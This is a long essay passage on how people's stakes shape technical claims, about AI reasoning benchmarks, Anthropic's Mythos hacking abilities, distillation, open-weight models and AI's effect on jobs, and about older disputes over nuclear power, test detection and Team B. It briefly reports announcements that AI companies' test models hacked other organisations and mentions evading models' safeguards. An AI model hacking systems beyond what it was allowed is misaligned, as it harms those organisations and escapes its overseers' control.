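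Checking each step can correct small slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move, and asked repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, their formula implies that a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of getting every move right. Without voting, the same model would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 moves right in a row. Because the researchers had already broken the task into steps, the result shows that models can carry out a plan reliably but doesn't show whether they can find one.

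The argument over puzzles has continued with later models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They again found abrupt falls in accuracy and took them as a sign of brittle shortcuts, because they expected real reasoning to get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the formula behind the table above, in which a constant rate of small errors produces abrupt falls. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking tasks and worked through the blocks in a systematic order.

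The Apple paper became famous much faster than the corrections did. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered its warnings, and that critics treated it as conclusive proof that the models were "stochastic parrots". The result was convenient for Apple, which had no leading reasoning model, and equally convenient for anyone who had predicted that language models would hit a wall. None of them had to invent anything, because Shojaee and colleagues did observe the failures.

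The paper recommends no law. People could use its result to argue that rules against catastrophic AI are premature, or that companies should not be allowed to sell such unreliable systems to hospitals, but neither argument follows easily from a model's mistakes in a disk puzzle. The paper's suggestion of fundamental barriers has been a poor forecast about reasoning in the behavioural sense. In November 2026, seventeen months after the paper, AI models produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson described.

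### Anthropic's claim of a leap in hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model demonstrated "a leap" in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The claim advertised Anthropic's product and made restricted access look necessary. It also supported calls for government action, such as *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, in which the think tank IAPS urged policymakers to treat these capabilities as a national security risk.

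Sceptics noticed that Anthropic's report on Mythos also served as advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who said it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test it, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a "step up" over earlier ones, with the clearest improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

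Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and divided Anthropic's claim into two parts: finding a flaw in a program, and then writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner doesn't want. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

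Some people had argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were about equal. They often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, or on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum. They may have had motives for doubting Anthropic, but their data would have misled a neutral reader too.

It was harder to tell whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos, but Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos found one minor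 flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

Other users were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, and Cloudflare said it raised few false alarms. But both were partners in Anthropic's programme. Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought Mythos's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. A fairer test would give an older model the same code and budget.

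Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, also expressed doubt, though he had a reason to believe the alarming version. Critics had accused him of being too alarmist about the model, and he replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

### Whether Chinese developers caught up by copying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. An answer that takes a lot of computing to produce can be reused many times, which appeals to developers who are short of computing power.

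The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and shows that Chinese companies now widely use distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

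If the official is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap again, and Chinese developers' success is weaker evidence of their skill. The official's claim suits American companies, whose terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and it suits officials who want to explain why limits on chip exports have not kept China further behind. Chinese developers would prefer to be credited with good engineering. All three of Reuters' sources on this point are anonymous, so readers can't check what they know or whom they work for.

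The documents show that developers distil American models, but not how much of the gap between Chinese and American models this closed. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and compare the difference in performance with the gap.

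There might be no single main reason for a model's improvement. In an invented example, a model scores 50 with neither distillation nor better engineering, 60 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Removing either one would lose 20 of the 30 points gained. An American official could truthfully say that distillation accounts for two-thirds of the improvement, and a Chinese engineer could say the same of better engineering.

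### Three questions about open-weight models

Distillation has become part of a wider fight over open-weight models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July that open models give American developers and defenders more tools, and asked other companies to sign a letter in support. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not a blanket ban on open models. Both positions fit their companies' businesses, since Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed.

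Arguments about open models often merge three questions. One is how far they lag behind closed models. Epoch's estimate of the lag for October 2026 was six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive in October or November, though Mythos Preview is so far ahead of the trend that matching it could take longer. Closing off a capability would then help defenders temporarily, by giving them some months to repair their software.

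Marginal risk is the harm people do with a new model minus the harm they would have done anyway with search engines, older open models and closed models whose safeguards they can evade. A powerful model can add little harm if an equally good one is already free, and a model far behind the best can add a great deal if it is the first that criminals can run without safeguards. AISLE's finding that small open models recognise some of the flaws Mythos found could therefore reassure people about the next release while making earlier releases look worse. As Huang argues, the calculation should also count the attacks that open models help defenders prevent.

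A company that hosts its own model can restrict access or add safeguards after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can stop distributing them but can't retrieve the copies. This is true of harmless models too, so it doesn't show that a release is dangerous. But a mistaken estimate of the added harm is more serious when the weights are open, because nobody can undo the release. Even closed releases are only partly reversible, since a company can't recall answers that a competitor has already used for distillation.

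Supporters of open release tend to infer that open models add little risk because they lag behind closed ones. Opponents tend to assume that a release will do harm because nobody can undo it. Both conclusions need evidence about how much harm a release would add, which the premises don't provide. Casado's podcast directly addressed this added harm, or marginal risk, which is the right question, though a firm whose business strategy involves open models has an interest in concluding that the risk is low.

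Three or four executives are too few to show whether people who favour open release generally rate open models as less capable. They might even rate them as more capable, because good open models strengthen the case that companies can rely on them. They might also rate the danger lower. A company that sells closed models, by contrast, would like customers to think open models are far behind and lawmakers to think they are dangerously close.

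A survey could test this by asking people whether they support open release, then asking them separately for the three estimates. It should include a question with a known answer, such as how many versions of Firefox an open-weight model had broken into in Epoch's test. If supporters and opponents differed only on added harm, they might have seen different evidence or put different weight on defenders' gains. If their answers about Firefox also differed, in the direction each side would want, motivated reasoning would be a more plausible explanation.

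### When someone benefits from a claim

People often dismiss a technical claim because whoever makes it stands to gain. Doing so would have been right for the black-box claim but wrong for the claim about Mythos's exploits. It doesn't help with distillation, because both sides stand to gain and they can't both be entirely wrong.

A claim that a company is equally likely to make whether or not it is true, like the safety-audit firm's alarm, should not change a reader's belief. The claim should lower her belief only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false. This can happen when a true claim would be easy to demonstrate. Suppose a company with a true claim publishes a demonstration 80% of the time and a bare assertion 20% of the time. A company with a false claim can't publish a demonstration, so it makes the bare assertion 70% of the time and says nothing 30% of the time. A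 reader who began at 50% should then lower her belief to 22% when she sees only the assertion.

Andreessen Horowitz's sentence did not mention any technique that had solved the black box problem, though including one would have had no downside. Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos is less suspicious, because real danger would also be a reason to keep the model private, and the company let a government institute test it.

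Knowing that a speaker has an interest in a claim helps a reader guess which evidence is missing. A company is likely to publicise the benchmarks on which its model improved most, so the reader can look for the ones it left out. Several speakers chosen by one organisation are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent witnesses.

The danger from AI doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it are sincere. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim complains that Amodei's policy proposals are too timid for someone who expects extreme danger, which makes it easy to dismiss him as another executive trying to shape regulation in his own favour. The mismatch is some reason to doubt that Amodei believes his warnings. But Hashim adds that if the warnings are right, ignoring them could be a fatal mistake.

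An admission deserves more trust if it hurts the speaker, but it isn't always obvious whether it does. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter asking for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, which cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their test models had hacked other organisations. The announcements embarrassed the companies and gave lawmakers a reason to regulate them, but they also showed customers how capable the models were. Records from the hacked organisations would be better evidence of what the models did than any guess about the companies' motives.

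## Technical claims in the debate over jobs

A worker who fears for her job has a more direct stake in what AI can do than most investors or campaigners, but we can't tell from her fear what she will want to believe. She has a case for retraining money or limits on layoffs if AI can do her work, and for keeping her job and her pay if it can't. Employers have mixed motives too. A manager who wants to cut staff can say AI has made them unnecessary, while one who wants to avoid a dispute with them can say AI is only a tool that helps them.

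### Opposite claims from people with jobs at stake

Some people who want to protect workers think AI is highly capable. In June 2026 former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers retrain. Raimondo warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The more work AI can take over, the stronger the case for such a programme. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which also have commercial reasons to rate AI highly.

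Others defend their work by pointing to what AI can't do. A radiologist writing in The New Republic objected to a forecast that AI would take over the "easy" scans, arguing that doctors learn to read hard scans by first reading thousands of easy ones. The radiologist added that inexperienced radiologists are more likely than experienced ones to accept a wrong reading from an AI. A radiologist has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but researchers can check the claim about inexperienced radiologists.

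Call-centre companies disagree about AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the chief executive of TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. But Fusion CX's *Call Center Jobs in India 2026* says that AI "has not eliminated agent roles". Fusion CX employs human agents and needs recruits, so it has a reason to be reassuring, though this doesn't show that it wants to avoid bargaining with them.

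An employer can also cut jobs without mentioning AI. Amazon said it was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs to remove layers of bureaucracy, according to *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026). Since Amazon sells AI services, it could have presented the cuts as proof that those services work. It may have wanted to avoid a fight over automation, or AI may have had little to do with the decision.

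Unions can bargain over AI without first settling what it can do. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios lets writers use AI if the company agrees, but doesn't let companies require it. These terms protect writers regardless of how well AI can write scripts.

### Doctorow's argument

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, thinks AI threatens jobs that it can't do. In a December 2025 speech at the University of Washington, partly reprinted as *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026), he said AI can help you do your job but can't do it for you. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he said AI companies still promise investors that employers will fire workers and split the saved wages with the AI company.

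In one of Doctorow's examples, a salesman tells a hospital company to fire nine out of ten radiologists. The company saves $20 million a year and pays half of it to the AI firm. The remaining radiologists have to check the machine's work very quickly and take the blame for any tumour it misses. Doctorow had already applied the argument to US federal workers in *AI can't do your job* (2025), with Elon Musk as the salesman and the government as the gullible boss.

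On this view, a worker can doubt AI's abilities and still reasonably fear losing her job to it, because her employer may overestimate them. Doctorow also said that if AI could do people's jobs, society would still have to work out what to do with the unemployed. His wish to protect workers therefore doesn't require him to doubt AI's abilities. But he has a tactical reason to doubt them, since he wants to burst the investment bubble, which he thinks depends on the belief that AI can replace highly paid staff.

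Doctorow also gave the technical reason that AI is "just a word guessing program" (quoted in Kagan-Kans). Miessler (2025) replied in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* that the speech showed no understanding of what AI is or where it is going. Doctorow's reason is weak, because models that produce one word after another have since proved famous theorems. His conclusion has held up better. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, no model met the standard for an employee.

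Doctorow has since put less weight on capability. The introduction to a June interview, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), calls worrying about whether AI can do your job "a blind alley". In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026), Doctorow compares AI to the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose consultants timed factory workers' movements more than a century ago. He argues that bosses bought Taylor's services, and now buy AI, to gain control over their workers, even when this raises costs and lowers quality.

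If he is right, an employer's decision to buy AI is poor evidence that it works. But bosses who want control could also buy AI that works well. It would be more informative to see whether companies keep paying once they know the tool's costs and error rates.

In a passage from his 2026 book, quoted by Solove (2026) in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow bets that people who call a tool "worse than useless" have had it forced on them, while people who praise it chose when and how to use it. Resentment could produce this pattern, but so could good judgment, because people who can choose will use a tool where it works. An employer could test this by letting a random half of its staff choose when to use a tool and requiring the other half to use it all the time. Both groups would then rate the same samples of the tool's work. If the staff required to use the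 tool gave lower ratings, being forced to use it would have affected their judgment.

### Who worries about losing a job

Pollsters more often ask workers whether they fear for their jobs than what they think AI can do, so there is little good evidence on whether having a job at stake predicts what people believe about AI's capabilities. A 2015 Pew Research Center survey suggests that people may see their own work differently. In it, 65% of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own jobs to still exist. One explanation is wishful thinking. Another is that people know more about the hard-to-automate parts of their own jobs than about those of other people's jobs.

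Fear of losing work varies by party. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried. But 30% of the sample said they were not working, and the last column of the table leaves them out.

| Group | Worried, all adults | Not working | Worried, workers only |
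|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 27% | about 48% |
| Republicans | 21% | 31% | about 31% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 26% | 43% | about 46% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 31% | 26% | about 42% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 8% | about 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 8% | 73% | about 31% |

The party gap grows from 14 points to about 17 among workers. The gap by AI use reverses, because many people who don't use AI don't have a job to lose. Only about 110 non-users were working, so the remaining four-point difference could easily be chance. Workers who use AI the most seem about as worried as those who use it the least.

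In YouGov's poll on AI reasoning, Democrats appeared slightly less likely than Republicans to rate AI as equal to humans or better. Combining that result with the figures above can't establish that fear for their jobs makes Democrats rate AI lower, because separate polls can't show whether the worried Democrats were the ones who gave the low ratings. YouGov's poll also included retired people, who have no job to lose.

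Worry also depends on more than beliefs about what AI can do. A Democrat who agrees with Doctorow would be worried but rate AI's abilities low. A Democratic programmer who thinks AI writes better code than she does would also be worried, but would rate its abilities high. A third Democrat might think AI could do his job but feel safe because he has a strong union.

Distrust of the government may explain some of the party gap. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports on a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and these people were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Most Democrats shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided. With a Republican in the White House, a Democrat may fear for her job partly because she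 expects no government help if she loses it.

A better study would ask people in several professions to rate AI in their own field and in the others. Suppose radiologists said that AI could do 40% of the tasks in radiology and 60% of those in law, while lawyers said the reverse. Fear of job loss could explain this, but so could each profession's knowledge of its own difficult cases. Researchers could compare the ratings with AI's measured results in both fields. They could also ask recently retired radiologists, who know the work but no longer depend on it. If they rated AI higher than working radiologists did, fear of job loss would be a more likely explanation.

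### From answering a call to replacing an agent

People arguing about jobs often move between three claims without noticing. "AI can do this task" is about measured performance. "AI can do this job" means that AI can do all of the job's tasks acceptably well, including the rare and difficult ones. "Firms will replace people" is a forecast that also depends on wages, customers, laws and managers' beliefs.

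OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the third kind of claim when he said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Evidence about tasks suggests a smaller effect. Ellspermann, who works for an outsourcing company, says in *Is AI Replacing Call Centers in the Philippines?* (2026) that AI resolves 25 to 40% of routine first-line enquiries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped human support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

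Suppose a company has 100 agents, routine enquiries take up 60% of their time, and AI resolves 40% of those enquiries. That removes 24 agents' worth of work. If the remaining agents each get through 15% more, the company needs only about 66 of them to handle the same number of enquiries. AI can't do any agent's whole job in this example, but 34 jobs could still disappear. But if cheaper support led customers to use about 50% more of it, the company would still need all 100 agents. AI with the same abilities could therefore leave employment unchanged or cut it by a third.

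Employment figures for call centres are also mixed. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. Yet the Philippines' contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million.

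Both sets of figures can be right, because employment can grow in one country while falling worldwide. The Philippine total also includes business services other than call centres. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Some of those jobs may have gone to AI and others to cheaper workers abroad.

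In Revelio Labs' data, call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to rise and fall with other office employment. After ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slowdown should have affected both, so this comparison is better evidence of an effect of AI than the worldwide total is. It still doesn't show whether chatbots answer customers well or employers merely expect them to.

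The growth in the Philippines is weak evidence that AI can't do the work. As The Straits Times notes, hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. But the original target would have required growth of almost 10% a year, so it may have been too optimistic. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be holding back hiring.

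Supporters of the opposite view sometimes cite figures from a longer period. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* notes that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. Most of those years came before chatbots could hold a useful conversation, so a large part of the growth can't be a response to modern AI.

Call-centre workers have reason to worry about even a small decline. Revelio Labs found that among former workers in the middle-income countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

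### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

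Someone who thinks AI is very capable can say it now does the work companies once gave to new graduates. Doctorow could accept the same figure and reply that salesmen have persuaded bosses to stop hiring. A third person could say AI hardly matters, since companies overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The researchers themselves mention both of these causes.

More than half of the gap depends on assuming that employment should have kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That growth would have brought employment to 33.4 million, but the actual figure was about 31.9 million. Even if no white-collar jobs had disappeared since April 2023, employment would still be about 800,000 below the trend line, because those 800,000 jobs never existed.

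The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the whole gap. Core white-collar industries had been losing jobs since late 2022, even as their output grew, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and the models of that time could do far less office work than today's. But in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but some of these industries may have hired unusually many people in 2021.

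To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know which companies reduced hiring and what happened to the work.

| Explanation | Where hiring should fall most | What should happen to the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what junior staff did | In teams that adopted AI, after they adopted it | Output and quality hold up with fewer people |
| Managers overestimate AI | In teams that adopted AI, or whose managers expect to | Errors, delays or overtime rise, and some companies hire again |
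| Pandemic hiring and interest rates | In companies that hired most in 2021 or depend most on borrowing, whether or not they use AI | Little change that follows the use of AI |

Only the first of these would be good evidence that AI can do the work. Even then, researchers would have to check that the remaining staff weren't just working longer hours.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. A Stanford study cited by The Straits Times found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because of weaker hiring. Both results can be true because the youngest workers are a small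 part of most occupations. Neither study measured whether AI did the work well.

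## Nuclear power, test detection and missile defence

The dispute over AI and jobs is too recent for anyone to know who judged the technology best. In four older disputes, about nuclear power, nuclear tests, Soviet forces and missile defence, experts with strong views on policy also made technical judgments. Those disputes began decades ago, so we can compare some of the judgments with what happened later.

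### How safe reactors were

In 1973 and 1974 American utilities ordered almost fifty nuclear plants a year. Whether they should build more depended partly on how often reactors would melt down and how many people each meltdown would kill. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown in every 20,000 years of plant operation, with an average of about 400 deaths per meltdown. That is 0.02 deaths a year per plant. In *Nuclear Power*, the physicist Bernard Cohen, a committed supporter of nuclear energy, estimated that air pollution from a coal plant causes about 25 deaths a year.

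Critics doubted that the emergency cooling would work, and they had some evidence. Crude small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that steam might keep the water away from the hot fuel. According to Cohen, better tests settled the matter in 1979, when the cooling worked even better than expected. He kept meeting young activists who had never heard of those tests and were eager to explain why the cooling could never work.

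The world's reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so the study's rate implies about one meltdown. There have been at least three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The study probably underestimated how often reactors melt down, though three or more meltdowns would happen by chance about 8% of the time even if its rate were right, and it covered American reactors, which differ from Chernobyl's. Its estimates of deaths were more accurate for accidents where a strong building contained the damage. Cohen estimates that Three Mile Island caused perhaps one extra case of cancer.

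Even if meltdowns were five times as frequent and ten times as deadly as the study's estimates, a nuclear plant would still cause only one death a year, compared with 25 for a coal plant.

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that political ideology shaped what influential people believed about the risks of nuclear energy. They argued that some elite groups worried about new technology partly as a substitute for criticising American society more directly. For example, someone who distrusted big corporations would readily believe that a corporation's reactor was dangerous.

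In October 1980, researchers from the same project wrote to 472 people with influence over American nuclear policy, and 274 replied. All 12 leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups called the risks unacceptable, compared with one in eight outside experts and one in five of 279 energy scientists surveyed separately. Most of the 12 also rated 11 of 13 possible problems, from plant design to sabotage, as very serious. Robert Cohen and Lichter (1983) suggest in *Nuclear Power* that the activists' opposition may have led to their views of the dangers, rather than the other way round, because the activists made so few distinctions between the dangers.

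That may be right, but 12 campaign leaders are a poor sample for testing a theory about ideology. The argument also applies to the nuclear industry. Most of the 127 industry respondents in the survey didn't consider any of the 13 problems very serious. They too made few distinctions, and they had businesses to protect.

The question "Are the risks acceptable?" is also partly about values. The activists thought that environmental, social and moral considerations should guide nuclear policy, while most of the others put engineering and economics first. Two people could agree on the chance of a meltdown and still answer differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Liberal Bias and Climate Science* similarly argues that when 65% of scientists in a later poll wanted more nuclear plants, their support mixed scientific knowledge with values, so it wasn't a scientific consensus like the one on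 the basics of climate science.

Political scientists argued over the theory from the start. In *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988), Charles Helm expressed scepticism and Rothman and Lichter replied. The two expected journalists to be especially sceptical about safety because they were especially liberal, and scientists to be free of ideological bias. Plutzer and colleagues ran a better test in *Ideology and Elites' Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (1998), interviewing random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. Ideology biased judgments of safety in all three groups, while profession had only a small effect.

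By contrast, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, found that in Colorado and New Mexico ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. A small sample can't explain the lack of a link among scientists, since 1,011 of them replied, compared with only 98 legislators. The two studies covered different topics, and ideology may matter less to scientists' judgments when the topic is as specific as the storage of nuclear waste.

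De Kirby and Nordhaus report in *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) that university scientists see nuclear power as riskier than scientists at federal or private laboratories do, and that life scientists see it as riskier than physical scientists do. These differences, like those between AI researchers at companies and universities, could come from knowledge, incentives or the kind of person who chooses each job.

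Newer studies of the public find that the link with ideology changes direction. McBeth, Warnement Wrobel and van Woerden (2023), in *Political ideology and nuclear energy*, analysed answers from 4,153 people and found that near the Idaho National Laboratory, a centre of reactor research, liberals were less favourable to nuclear energy than conservatives. The pattern didn't hold consistently across the United States. In *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* (2023), ideology was the most central factor, yet conservatives tended to call nuclear power a good investment whose risks outweighed its benefits, and liberals tended to say the opposite. If people simply adjusted their view of the risks to fit the policy they wanted, the group that called nuclear power a good investment should also have tended to say that its benefits outweighed its risks.

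### How small a nuclear test seismographs could identify

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on nuclear tests. Each side needed to know whether it could catch the other cheating. A test in the air spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, but a well-contained underground test does not. The physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe explained that only seismic waves would reveal such a test, and that inspectors who wanted scientific proof would have to find and sample the residue underground. After Rainier, a test in Nevada in September 1957 with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, most of that residue lay within about 55 feet of the explosion.

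Noticing a tremor is easier than identifying it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If seismic stations all around the event record a push as the first movement, it was probably an explosion. But when the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement, and a small bomb looks like one of the many small earthquakes that happen every year.

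Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that experts from East and West met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. They agreed that a network of about 180 control posts could identify most events down to about 5 kilotons. For underground explosions, they had to extrapolate from a single test, Rainier.

That October, American scientists set off more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. The first seismic movements were weaker than the Geneva experts had assumed. The limit for identification rose to about 20 kilotons, and the expected number of unidentified events above 5 kilotons grew about tenfold. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts at Geneva and helped negotiate the earlier estimate, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals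 of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviet negotiators wanted to keep the original system and, Time reported, refused for months to listen to the new evidence.

Then the physicist Albert Latter worked out that a country could cheat on a test ban by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The gas would push on the walls too gently to crack the rock, and much less of the energy would become seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. An explosion in a salt cavity in 1966 confirmed the effect, but with a factor of about 70. Hiding a 10-kiloton explosion this way would take a hole roughly 100 metres across, deep underground, and somewhere to put the excavated rock or salt without anyone noticing.

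Opponents of a test ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, could cite the large muffling factor and assume that Soviet engineers would manage the digging. Supporters could cite the difficulty of the digging and assume that seismographs would improve. Neither side had to misreport a measurement, because the evidence allowed a wide range of estimates.

They also differed over how good detection had to be. An opponent could demand that the network catch almost every test, while a supporter could say that it only had to make cheating too risky. Suppose a network has a 30% chance of catching any one secret test, and a country needs five tests to develop a new weapon. The chance that all five go unnoticed is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so the network may well meet the supporter's standard even though it falls far short of the opponent's.

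Richards and Zavales write that the most important technical issues in monitoring a full test ban were all apparent by 1963, but that people generally believed seismology couldn't police underground tests. That year's treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Seismologists then greatly improved their instruments and methods, and by the late 1980s they could monitor tests above about 10 kilotons with high confidence, even if the tests were muffled in underground cavities. In 2006 stations around the world detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. Detection improved as supporters of a ban had said it would, but muffling does work, as opponents had argued, so very small tests are still hard to rule out.

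### Team B and Soviet intentions

In 1976 a similar argument about worst cases broke out within American intelligence, whose agencies regularly produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. A board of outside advisers to the president thought these estimates understated the threat, and persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outside experts examine the same secret data. Senator Gary Hart pointed out in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending and the prospects for arms control.

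Three outside panels studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives, according to Fandom's *Team B*. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. That panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority over the United States and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

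The Senate committee supported outside review and found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively, with give and take between the two sides. But it concluded that choosing members from only one segment of opinion had settled the objectives panel's outcome in advance. The intelligence agencies also weakened their case by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious outsiders. Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

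Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two reports but declined to say which was correct.

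Moynihan is right that one-sided reviewers can be useful, because they may find evidence that everybody else missed. But the government shouldn't have counted the panel's overall conclusion as independent evidence, since its members would probably have reached that conclusion whatever the files contained. Their specific criticisms deserved attention because other people could check them.

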